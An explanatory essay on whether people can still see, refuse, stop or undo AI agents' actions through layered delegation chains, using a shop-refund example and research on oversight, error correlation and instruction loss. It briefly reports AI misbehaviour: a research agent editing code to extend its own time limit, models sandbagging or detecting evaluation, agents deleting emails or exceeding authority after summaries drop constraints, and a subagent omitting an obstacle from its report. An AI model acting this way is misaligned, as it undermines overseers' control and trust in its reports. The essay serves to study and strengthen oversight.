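# Layered AI delegation and the ability to intervene at each layer

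## What a delegation chain is and what it takes to intervene in one

A delegation chain runs from a person, through one or more AI agents, to the tool that acts on the outside world. Each link passes part of the task to the next. People delegate so that nobody has to do or watch everything. The worry is that the person at the top stays answerable for work they can no longer see, refuse, redirect, stop or undo. Each added layer of AI could make this worse, depending on how the layers work.

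### Agents, tools and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is finished or it needs a person.

A tool is any software that the agent can use, such as an order database or a payment service. The model cannot operate it directly. It writes out a request, the tool call, and a surrounding program, the harness, reads that request and runs it. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines the harness as the infrastructure that "mediates between model output and external action". It also keeps track of the work between one model response and the next. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and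 guardrails that the model works under.)

Most intervention happens in this gap between proposing an action and carrying it out. The harness can check a permission there, or pause at an approval gate until a person accepts or rejects the action. Liu places approval gates, the rules for ending the loop and the operator's override in three different parts of the harness. A product can therefore have a careful approval gate but a poor way of interrupting work that has already begun.

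Agents can also use other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and gives the parts to other agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one of those parts. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), delegation requires transferring responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work.

OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways for one agent to pass work to another. In a handoff, control passes to the next agent, which is then responsible for the reply. When a manager agent instead calls a specialist as a tool, the specialist returns its result to the manager, which stays responsible for the answer. In OpenAI's sample code for a handoff, a triage agent passes the conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent. After a handoff to the refund agent, the customer deals with that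 agent directly, so there are no more agents between the person and the action than before, but the triage agent no longer oversees what follows. Calling an agent as a tool does put an extra agent in between, but the caller is still involved when the result returns.

Each link in the chain is a layer: the person, an orchestrator, a subagent, a tool or an outside service. Depth is the number of layers from the person to the action. Breadth is the number of agents working side by side at one layer.

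### A complaints backlog

For example, a shop manager with 200 unanswered complaints asks an assistant to clear them and to refund the customers whose goods arrived damaged. The assistant calls an orchestrator, which starts three subagents. One looks up orders in the shop's database, one issues refunds through a payment service, and one emails the customers. All three return their results to the orchestrator, so they are agents called as tools. The refund branch is five layers deep (manager, assistant, orchestrator, refund subagent, payment service), and the subagent layer has a breadth of three.

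The branches differ a great deal in their commit points, the moments after which the acting tool can no longer take an action back. Looking up an order leaves nothing to take back because it doesn't change the shop's records, but a wrong lookup can lead to a wrong refund a moment later.

E-mail has a measurable commit point. If the shop uses Gmail, the sender has five seconds by default to undo a message and can extend this to thirty, according to Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023). After that, the message can't be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The "Undo" option described in Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* appears on the sender's screen right after sending, but the manager, three layers above the e-mail subagent, is probably not looking at that screen. If the subagent sends a message every two seconds,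 the default window covers two or three messages out of 200.

Suppose the shop issues refunds through Stripe, a payments company. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the customer sees the credit roughly five to ten business days after the refund starts. But Stripe allows only some card refunds to be canceled, for a short period, and only from the Dashboard, its web control panel. Programs use a separate interface, the API, and the function in Stripe's *Cancel a refund* works only on refunds that are still waiting for the customer to do something, such as supply bank details. So a subagent that works through the API can start a card refund but can't cancel it, while the manager can if she acts quickly. Once the window closes, the remedy in Stripe's *Canceling a refund* is to create a new charge for the same amount. This compensates for the refund more than it undoes it, and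 with a payment link it depends on the customer agreeing to pay.

### Six ways to intervene

Suppose the manager's instruction loses a detail as it passes down the chain, and the refund subagent starts refunding late parcels as well as damaged ones. She could respond in any of six ways.

- Seeing: she finds out what the refund subagent is doing, or is about to do, while the knowledge is still of use.
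- Refusing: she rejects a refund at an approval gate, before it runs.
- Redirecting: she changes the instruction and lets the work continue, for instance with vouchers for the late parcels.
- Stopping: she halts the work, including whatever the subagents have already begun.
- Revoking permission: she withdraws the subagent's access to the payment service, so that its next request fails whether or not a stop command has reached it.
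- Undoing: she cancels the refunds that Stripe still lets her cancel.

Existing products support refusing and revoking fairly well. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the company's connection for AI agents, which uses an open standard for linking models to tools. Stripe labels creating a refund "Human confirmation" there, and separately advises users to turn on tool approval in their own agent software. A user can revoke an agent's session from a settings page, and an administrator can revoke a colleague's. But revoking covers only the account and environment currently on view. If the manager had given the agent access to two shops' accounts, she would have to revoke it in both.

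Work becomes harder to see and redirect as more agents are involved. Anthropic lets users choose whether each action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can also show a complete plan for approval before it does anything, and the user can still step in during the work. But the company acknowledges that subagents raise new questions, since the work is no longer "neatly visible as a single thread of actions".

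Tomašev and colleagues give a structural reason for the difficulty. If agent A delegates to B, and B passes part of the task to C, then A may have no arrangement with C. B may not want to reveal its supplier, and the agents may use incompatible ways of monitoring. They suggest it is more practical for B to check C's work and send A a signed report, which leaves A monitoring how well B monitors C. In the shop, the manager would read the orchestrator's account of the refunds instead of checking the refunds themselves. This can work, but it depends on how well the orchestrator checks them.

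### What an intervention depends on

Having a button for each of the six acts would not be enough. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and name four things that effective oversight needs:

- Knowledge: a realistic idea of what the system can do, where its limits are and how it fails.
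- Observation: being able to see and interpret the intermediate steps as well as the final output.
- Control: being able to direct the system, for example by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation or forbidding certain actions.
- Timely intervention: stepping in to pause, redirect, revise, roll back or shut down before errors compound.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button is of little use to a manager who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh find that the builders of the systems they observed put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. They attribute this partly to convenience, because adding another prompt is easy, whereas a record of the agent's work that users can follow takes careful design.

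Recording everything is not enough for observation either. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five agents, in which researchers asked the system which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the raw log was 7,230 words long. If each of the shop's complaints produced a log that long, the manager would have about 1.4 million words to read.

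Guidance from AI developers and governments has converged on a principle of interruptibility. People should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls that let them do this. Developers should build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop. Whoever controls the system in which the agent runs is responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

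The clause about tampering matters because a limit does little to constrain an agent that can rewrite it. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, and some experiments ran past the researchers' time limit. Passi and Singh recount that the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

The words "at any point" are harder to satisfy, because no agent design can lengthen Gmail's thirty-second window for unsending a message. The shop can put the check earlier, by holding messages as drafts until someone has looked at a sample, or by releasing refunds in small batches. For actions with an early commit point, people have to rely mainly on refusing rather than undoing.

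### Points that exist and points that work

An intervention point is a place in the chain where a person, or a check acting for them, can intervene. A nominal intervention point exists in the design, while an effective one changes what happens when used. Passi and Singh describe a single-agent case in which a check existed but could not catch a fault. A laboratory asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, which meant averaging the data for each fly and then across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's tolerance check, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

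Adding layers can add points where intervention is effective. When the work is split three ways, the e-mail subagent needs no access to the payment service. The orchestrator can narrow the permissions it passes down so that a subagent never holds more than its parent, a practice known as attenuation. Its request to the refund subagent is also a separate message, which a simple program could compare with the manager's rule about damaged goods. A single agent doing the whole job might never write such a message. The payment service, at the bottom, also enforces its own limits, whatever the agents above it request. Stripe does not allow refunds above the original charge or to a different card.

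The same boundaries can also reduce what the manager sees or controls. Suppose she had started with a single assistant, whose approval prompt showed her each complaint next to the proposed refund. With an orchestrator and a subagent in between, the prompt may show only a payment number and an amount, because the subagent received nothing else. She can still click "reject", but she can no longer tell whether a complaint is about a late parcel or a damaged one. Or the prompt may go to the orchestrator, which approves it without her. Both problems can occur without anyone removing a check. Splitting the work may even add checks, and OpenAI warns developers that doing so too early creates "more approval surfaces without necessarily making the workflow better". People may also read each prompt less carefully when there are more of them, and a long chain can leave it unclear who is accountable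 when a mistake gets through.

So the number of nominal intervention points can rise while the number of effective ones falls, or the reverse. Which happens depends on what information crosses each boundary, who holds the permissions, how far a stop command travels and whether anyone has time to look, so counting layers is not enough to tell. The quantity that matters is intervention capacity, the probability that someone, or a check acting for them, notices a fault arising at a given layer and halts it before its commit point. For the late-parcel refunds, it is the chance of catching each refund before Stripe's cancellation window closes.

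## How control adds up or leaks away across layers

An extra layer reduces the capacity to intervene in one simple calculation and increases it in another. In the first, each layer loses a little of what the person wanted, and these losses compound. In the second, each layer is another chance to catch a fault, so a fault is less likely to get past all of them. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Which one fits a real delegation chain depends on whether its layers check the work or only pass it along, and on whether the checks tend to miss the same faults.

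### Losses that multiply

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) wanted to explain why companies do not grow forever. He assumed that each subordinate carries out only a fraction *a* of what the superior intends. If *a* is the same at every level and nobody lower down makes up for the loss, the bottom level of a company with *n* levels, counting the top one, carries out *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of what the top manager intends. With *a* at 0.9, that is 90% after one handover, 81% after two and 59% after five.

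The shop's refund branch has four handovers. The last is a software call to the payment service, Stripe, which either carries it out as written or rejects it, so little control is lost there. If each of the other three preserved 90% of the control, about 73% would remain.

*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reproduces at length Williamson's argument that control leaks even when subordinates fully share their superior's goals. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's sketch of an owl, the result was recognizably a cat. Reports lose detail on the way up, just as instructions do on the way down. A top manager whose time is already full can take in news of a new department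 only by taking in less detail about the existing ones.

Economists still disagree about how much adding levels limits a firm's growth. In *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, Goubko and Mishin review later models, including one from 1978 by Calvo and Wellisz that treats *a* as the effort people choose to make. In that model, a firm's ability to grow depends on how its managers monitor employees. If employees can't tell when they are being watched, the number of levels doesn't limit growth. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, the number of levels may or may not limit growth, depending on which reasonable parameter values are used.

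The evidence from real firms is only indirect. Canback (2003), in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, tested the idea on 784 large US manufacturers and found that diseconomies of scale hurt growth and profitability, while economies of scale helped. That fits Williamson's account, but it concerns firm size and doesn't isolate the loss at each level. For AI agents, a has to be measured. The dispute suggests that a depends partly on how people monitor, so one shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of layers.

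### Misses that multiply

The usual argument for redundancy is an optimistic calculation in which several mediocre checks add up to a fairly good barrier. Suppose there are n checks between a fault and its commit point, each catches the fault with probability p, and one catch is enough to halt the work. The probability that every check misses the fault is then (1−p)ⁿ. If p is 0.5, one check lets through half the faults, two let through a quarter, and four let through about 6%.

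The shop could have four checks on each refund: the subagent's reading of the complaint, the orchestrator's review, a simple program that applies the manager's rule about damaged goods, and the manager's approval gate. But the formula assumes that when one check misses a fault, the others are no more likely to miss it. This assumption probably fails if the subagent and the orchestrator run on the same model and read the same ambiguous complaint.

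Suppose instead that for 30% of faults the four checks act as one, so that either all of them catch the fault or all of them miss it. For the other 70% they stay independent. The share that gets through is then

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.19,

or about 19%, three times the independent figure. In general it is c(1−p) + (1−c)(1−p)ⁿ, where c is the share of faults on which the checks act as one. Adding checks shrinks only the second term. In this example no number of checks can bring the misses below 15%. A fifth check lowers them from 19% to 17%, while halving c lowers them to 13%, so it pays more to make the checks different than to add another.

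In this simple model, c also equals the correlation between the misses of any two checks, so readers can compare c with published measurements.

### How alike AI checks are

Copies of one model often make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another swarm to create something impressive, more than half picked one of the same two kinds of project, and those agents hit similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

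A shared branch name is harmless, but Anthropic infers that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. It expects agents in real-world use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on its Claude models.

Those agents were making choices rather than checking anyone's work. Panels of AI judges, in which several models grade the same item, are closer to what a delegation chain needs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items, each labeled by a hundred people. For most items, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. Individual models disagreed with the human majority on 28% to 36% of items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

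Nine judges did better than one. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, while a typical single judge was wrong on about a third. The nine judges' result was still far worse than the redundancy formula predicts. They disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, so a rule that halted work at any disagreement would have halted most of it. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree.

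Models from different companies tend to make the same errors, so combining them helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on picking the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The errors of frontier models from different companies overlapped about as much as those of Google's Gemini models did with one another. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was only 0.07. A weaker model can therefore be a more independent check, although a majority vote of the three frontier models was still more accurate (93.3%) than that of a mixed panel of eleven (91.5%).

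Errors are most correlated among copies of a single model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), copies of one small model bet on the answers to questions. Increasing the number of copies from five to forty did not improve accuracy. Giving the copies distinct roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, cut the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, and mixing two model families brought it to 0.40. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shops, found a similar gap between judges from the same family (0.53) and judges from different families (0.34).

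All four teams convert the average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n−1)ρ):

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
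| Three frontier models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Ten copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |

The last column shows how much independent information the votes carry. It doesn't predict how often a panel is right, and two panels with the same average correlation can fail in different patterns. Still, a c of 0.3 seems a reasonable guess for AI checks, though it may be too optimistic for frontier models.

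*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects to all such figures because the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline one picks. If some questions are hard, models will fail on them together without depending on each other in any deeper sense. Kohli tried to allow for this by using human disagreement as a measure of difficulty, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall on the main dataset. The dispute matters less to the shop manager, because a refund that slips past four checks costs the same whatever the reason, but it does affect the remedy. Swapping in another company's model can help with blind spots that come from training, but not with complaints that are hard for every model to interpret. A program that looks up the damage code in the order record can fail for different reasons, such as a clerk's typing error.

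Agents that check each other's work can also lose their independence by talking to each other. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision where the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups running on most of its models chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of its Mythos 5 model reached about 85%. If an orchestrator shows each reviewer the earlier verdicts, the reviewers may repeat them instead of judging independently.

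### Layers that both garble and check

Most agent layers do some of each. Let f be the chance that the work is already off track when it reaches a layer. Suppose the layer spots and repairs such a fault with probability p, and knocks good work off track with probability 1−a. The chance that the work is off track when it leaves is then

f(1−p) + (1−f)(1−a).

If a is 0.9 and no layer checks the work it receives, five layers leave the work off track 41% of the time, which is Williamson's result. If each layer also repairs half the faults that reach it, the figure falls to about 16%, and it stays below 17% however many layers there are. Such a layer improves work that arrives off track more than 17% of the time, but below that rate it adds more faults than it repairs. So whether to add a layer depends partly on how good the layers above it are.

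This is only a sketch, and a layer can repair a fault only if it has something to compare the work with. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss an older model in which monitoring offsets the distortion, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. They are right about a layer that sees only the message from the layer above, but what a layer can look up matters more than its position in the chain. If the orchestrator hands over a list of 60 orders to refund, nothing in it shows the refund subagent that 20 of them were merely late. A check that can read the manager's own instruction and the order records can correct the list, even at the bottom of the chain.

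A layer may also be able to check a request but not do so. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that safety training and system instructions set this range for current AI systems, and that a model complies with whatever doesn't trigger a hard violation. Refunding a late parcel breaks no safety rule, so every agent in the shop might pass the request along without checking it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge a request or ask a person about it when it is technically safe but ambiguous.

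### Motives and spans of control

Williamson's losses arise even when subordinates are willing. The principal-agent problem arises when the person doing the work has their own aims and may withhold information or act against the delegator's intentions. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda. But a similar problem arises when developers reward a model using an imperfect measure of what they want and the model exploits the loopholes. Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or could tell when researchers were evaluating them.

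They expect the problem to change once the agents in a chain work for different companies. If the shop hires a refund agent from a vendor that charges per completed refund, the vendor gains from approving doubtful claims. This would lower a and make the agent's reports less reliable as a basis for checking.

Span of control is the number of subordinates one manager can supervise effectively. According to Goubko and Mishin, it is between 4 and 10 in most organizations. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to two questions about AI: how many worker agents an orchestrator can coordinate, and how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. An orchestrator doesn't get tired, but it can become a bottleneck in speed and computing capacity, and if it fails, everything below it is affected. Neither question has a single right answer. Tomašev and colleagues argue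 that critical tasks justify a narrower span and its higher cost, while routine tasks can be overseen more loosely.

For a given number of workers, a narrower span of control requires more levels. In an example from van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, a hundred workers need three levels if each manager handles ten people and four if each handles five. The narrower span gives each manager more time per subordinate but adds another handover. Which arrangement loses less control depends on whether more is lost by giving each manager more subordinates or by adding a handover.

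### Liability firebreaks

Responsibility can also weaken along a chain. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, where so many steps separate a person's intention from the final action that nobody can reasonably expect her to audit the last agent. Their general rule is that each party is liable to the one that contracted it. If A delegates to B and B to C, A holds B responsible for the whole task, including C's part, and B seeks recourse from C.

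One proposal for long chains is to add liability firebreaks, set in advance by contract. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it in the chain, without passing any on, or stop and ask the person for new authority. The firebreaks would be stricter for actions that nobody can reverse, such as a financial trade or an e-mail to an outsider.

Of these options, only halting gives the manager a chance to refuse or redirect, provided the request includes enough information for her to judge it. Halting also restarts Williamson's count, because she states her intention again. Accepting liability means that someone compensates her after a wrong refund, and it helps prevent one only by giving whoever pays a reason to check. Software has no money, so a company or a deposit has to back the promise, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put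 up a financial stake before they start. The firebreak is still a proposal, and a busy vendor might well prefer to price in the liability and never halt.

### Experiments on team structure

If an orchestrator works as a check, teams with one should make fewer errors than teams without one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. All the systems had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget. In the "independent" teams, agents worked in parallel and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralized" teams, an orchestrator divided the task and checked results over several rounds.

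The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' token use, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong final answers. The corresponding ratio for failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, centralized teams 46.3% and independent teams 37.0%.

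*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound that helps show why 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. If n agents do separate parts of a job and any uncorrected error spoils the whole, the job fails at most n times as often as a single part does. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents, so the bound limits their ratio to four. A hub that checks the agents' work reduces these failures. If each of the shop's three subagents goes wrong 10% of the time, at least one does so in 27% of jobs. If the orchestrator catches half of those errors, 14% of jobs still go wrong.

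Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members checked each other's work, either through an orchestrator or in debate, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralized teams left out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8–25.2%. But they took about 28 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent, which left less of a fixed budget for the task itself. This may be why fewer factual errors didn't lead to more completed tasks. The extra turns could still be worthwhile for someone who cares mainly about catching faults before they do damage.

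Merely telling agents they are in a hierarchy seems to do little. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told them to form teams, another prescribed roles, and a "CEO hierarchy" prompt named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad under all three.

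The choice of model mattered far more. In swarms of 80, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and left most of them unmerged, while newer models merged most of theirs. The experiment measured teamwork, so it can't show whether a chief executive catches faults. It does suggest that a job title in a prompt is a weak substitute for changing who receives and checks whose work, as Kim and colleagues did.

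### Folding agents together and limiting depth

An orchestrator can shorten a chain by doing a subtask itself instead of delegating it to a subagent. The best evidence for doing so comes from Kim and colleagues' planning tasks, on which centralized teams did 50% worse than single agents. To craft an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. In financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, centralized teams did 81% better than single agents.

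Across the benchmarks, adding agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, though it is based on six benchmarks and models from 2025. If it holds for stronger models, there will be less reason to split work as single agents improve. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that for short, low-stakes and predictable tasks, the overhead of delegating can exceed the value of the task.

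None of this measures the ability to intervene. Merging the refund subagent into the orchestrator would remove a handover and give the manager one thread of work to follow, but it would also lose the narrower permissions and the checkable refund request that came with splitting the work. Merging looks like a clear gain for order lookups. For refunds, I expect the separate permissions to be worth the extra handover, as long as the request includes the reason for the refund.

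A blunter approach is to cap the depth of delegation, for example by barring subagents from starting other subagents. This is simple because the harness only has to count layers, and nobody needs to know a, p or c. A cap also limits the damage when layers don't check anything, and it keeps the chain to the acting agent short enough that a person could plausibly audit it.

The main objection to limiting depth is that the remaining layers have to take on the work. An orchestrator that has to supervise a hundred subagents because the rules forbid a middle layer will probably check each of them less well. A depth limit can also conflict with verification. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting any task whose result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, and splitting the parts again until someone can check each one. A single delegator could do all that splitting without adding depth,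 but with large tasks it would soon have more subagents than it could supervise well.

The number of layers is also a crude measure of how much control is lost. Stripe's own refund limits make the chain safer even though they sit in an extra layer. A handoff can remove oversight without adding a layer.

A fixed limit still makes sense as a backstop against agents that keep spawning other agents. A better main safeguard would be to count the handovers since the work was last checked against the person's own instruction, and to allow fewer as the commit point gets closer. The shop could then let order lookups pass through any number of agents, while any refund outside the manager's rule would have to go back to her first.

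## What is lost when a task is handed down and reported back

Suppose the shop manager adds a rule to her instruction: "no refund above 100 dollars without asking me." The assistant gives the job to the orchestrator, which writes a task for the refund subagent. While the subagent works through the complaints, the harness shortens its long history. The subagent then sends back a short report. The rule can disappear at any of these steps without changing anything on the manager's screen, where her own message still contains it.

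Only experiments with several agents test layers directly. Experiments with one agent over many turns show what can go wrong inside any single layer of a chain.

### Rewriting the task

The orchestrator writes a new message to the subagent instead of forwarding the manager's. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal AI agents, calls the interface between orchestrator and subagent "fundamentally a prompt". The orchestrator describes the task in ordinary language, so the accuracy of the description depends on how well the orchestrator writes. A typed contract with a required field for the maximum refund would let a program reject a task that left the field empty.

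The subagent may have only the information it is given for the task. In the system behind *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), subagents can't read the orchestrator's conversation and work only from the instructions, notes and files they receive. If the shop's orchestrator writes "refund the customers on this list whose goods arrived damaged" and doesn't mention the cap, the refund subagent won't know there is one. It will follow its instructions and refund a 140-dollar lamp without asking.

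Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of handoff in *Lost in Delegation*. They asked four models for simple facts, such as the release years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator had to send each item to an executor (their word for a subagent), which started with a fresh context and returned only its final answer. On facts from before the models' training cutoff, both arrangements got 77% right. On newer facts, the single agent got 75% and the delegating system 66%. Letting the orchestrator choose when to delegate didn't help (64%).

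Part of the gap came from rewriting questions before handing them down. Asked about a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told its executor to find the release year of a song with the same title, and the executor correctly answered 2015. When GPT-5 added the type of work to a request about a recent book, it got the type right only 4–6% of the time. Single agents also make such guesses, though less often, and their guesses appear alongside the search results that contradict them. A person at the top sees her question and a plausible answer, but not the different question the executor answered.

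### Passing it on unchanged

Handovers lose much less when each agent only has to repeat the message. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs of twelve facts, including deadlines and prohibitions, through six agents in a row. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts through all six handovers in every message format, while a very small model kept 61–82%.

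For the strong model, Williamson's fraction *a* averaged at least 99.5% per handover, far above the 90% in the earlier example. Most of the small loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief into the required format, so a formula that assumes equal loss at every handover would misrepresent where it occurred.

These agents were told to pass everything on, whereas an orchestrator that splits a job has to choose what to include. Zeng cites an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes such drops to stages that transform the content. In the shop, too, the cap is probably most at risk where the orchestrator decides what the refund subagent needs to know, and a capable agent that only forwards the task probably adds little risk.

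Once an error is in the message, though, it tends to stay. Zeng changed one person's name halfway along the chain, and the wrong name survived the remaining three handovers in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format. If an agent changed the cap to 1,000 dollars, the agents below it would never receive the right figure.

### Summarizing a long history

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the harness usually has a model summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction, and it can happen in any layer.

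In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modeled an experiment on a reported inbox deletion. They asked an agent to suggest e-mails to delete but not to act until the user said so. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted e-mails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

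Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall, but dropped 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6% of the instructions about what to build. Salle and colleagues suspect that the summarizing model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature from its own files, but a prohibition may not be recorded anywhere outside the original instructions.

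The losses compound, since each new summary draws on the one before. In longer runs with three rules against cheating, the first summary lacked about one rule on average and the tenth about two, although the summarizing prompt asked for constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7.

In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, only 17% of constraints survived. Those tests mostly used open-weight models and stated each rule once, at the start of a very long history, so the 81% from real sessions is probably the better guide to current products. Even so, a one-in-three chance of losing the rule "don't refund above 100 dollars" would be too high for the shop.

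Summarizing a task does harm when it omits constraints, not when it only shortens the text. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents never exceeded their authority when the summary kept the constraints, but exceeded it 87% of the time when the summary left them out. The scenarios gave agents an unsafe action they could take, so 87% is not the rate to expect in everyday use.

The manager can't see a summary that the harness writes inside the refund subagent. She could repeat her rule, but she would have to know that she needed to, and her message would reach the assistant first. Repeating an instruction also doesn't always work. When Wang and colleagues restated theirs right after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 of 100 sessions.

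### Long sessions and repeated edits

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested single agents in a software-debugging conversation of up to 25 turns with eight formatting rules. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time.

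Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while positive duties persist is broader than the data support. The 73% and 33% figures describe one ban in one model. Mistral's ban on code blocks also slipped, but its other three bans held at 87% or above. Gemma 4 almost never broke any rule, and Qwen 3.5 failed more than half the time to end its response with a set marker, which was a positive duty. Gamage did not test rules with real consequences, such as a spending limit.

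The experiment does suggest that anyone reading reports will have trouble telling whether a subagent is still obeying a ban, because obeying one leaves no trace in its responses the way performing a required action does. If the manager asks for an order number with each refund and always gets one, she learns little about whether the subagent still respects the cap.

The work itself can deteriorate too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers and recipes. Each model made an edit and then reversed it, ten times, for a total of 20 interactions. A perfect model would have returned the original document. Three frontier models lost 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. However, 17 of the 19 preserved Python code almost perfectly.

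Laban and colleagues tested one model at a time, but each edit took place in a new session that received only the documents and a fresh instruction. This resembles passing a file through many agents. The experiment shows how a shared refund list could deteriorate, but it did not test whether the cap would be preserved.

Even the best model recovered only about 97% of the document after making a single edit and reversing it, so restoring a saved copy is safer than asking an agent to reverse its changes.

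### The report back

A subagent can leave the difficulties it met out of its report. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' cases, the orchestrator told an executor to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site refused access, the executor didn't mention this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle.

When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of items correctly, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52% when it could choose. The items weren't identical across the arrangements, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. But a single agent receives the refusal directly and can try another source, while an orchestrator receives only the executor's report.

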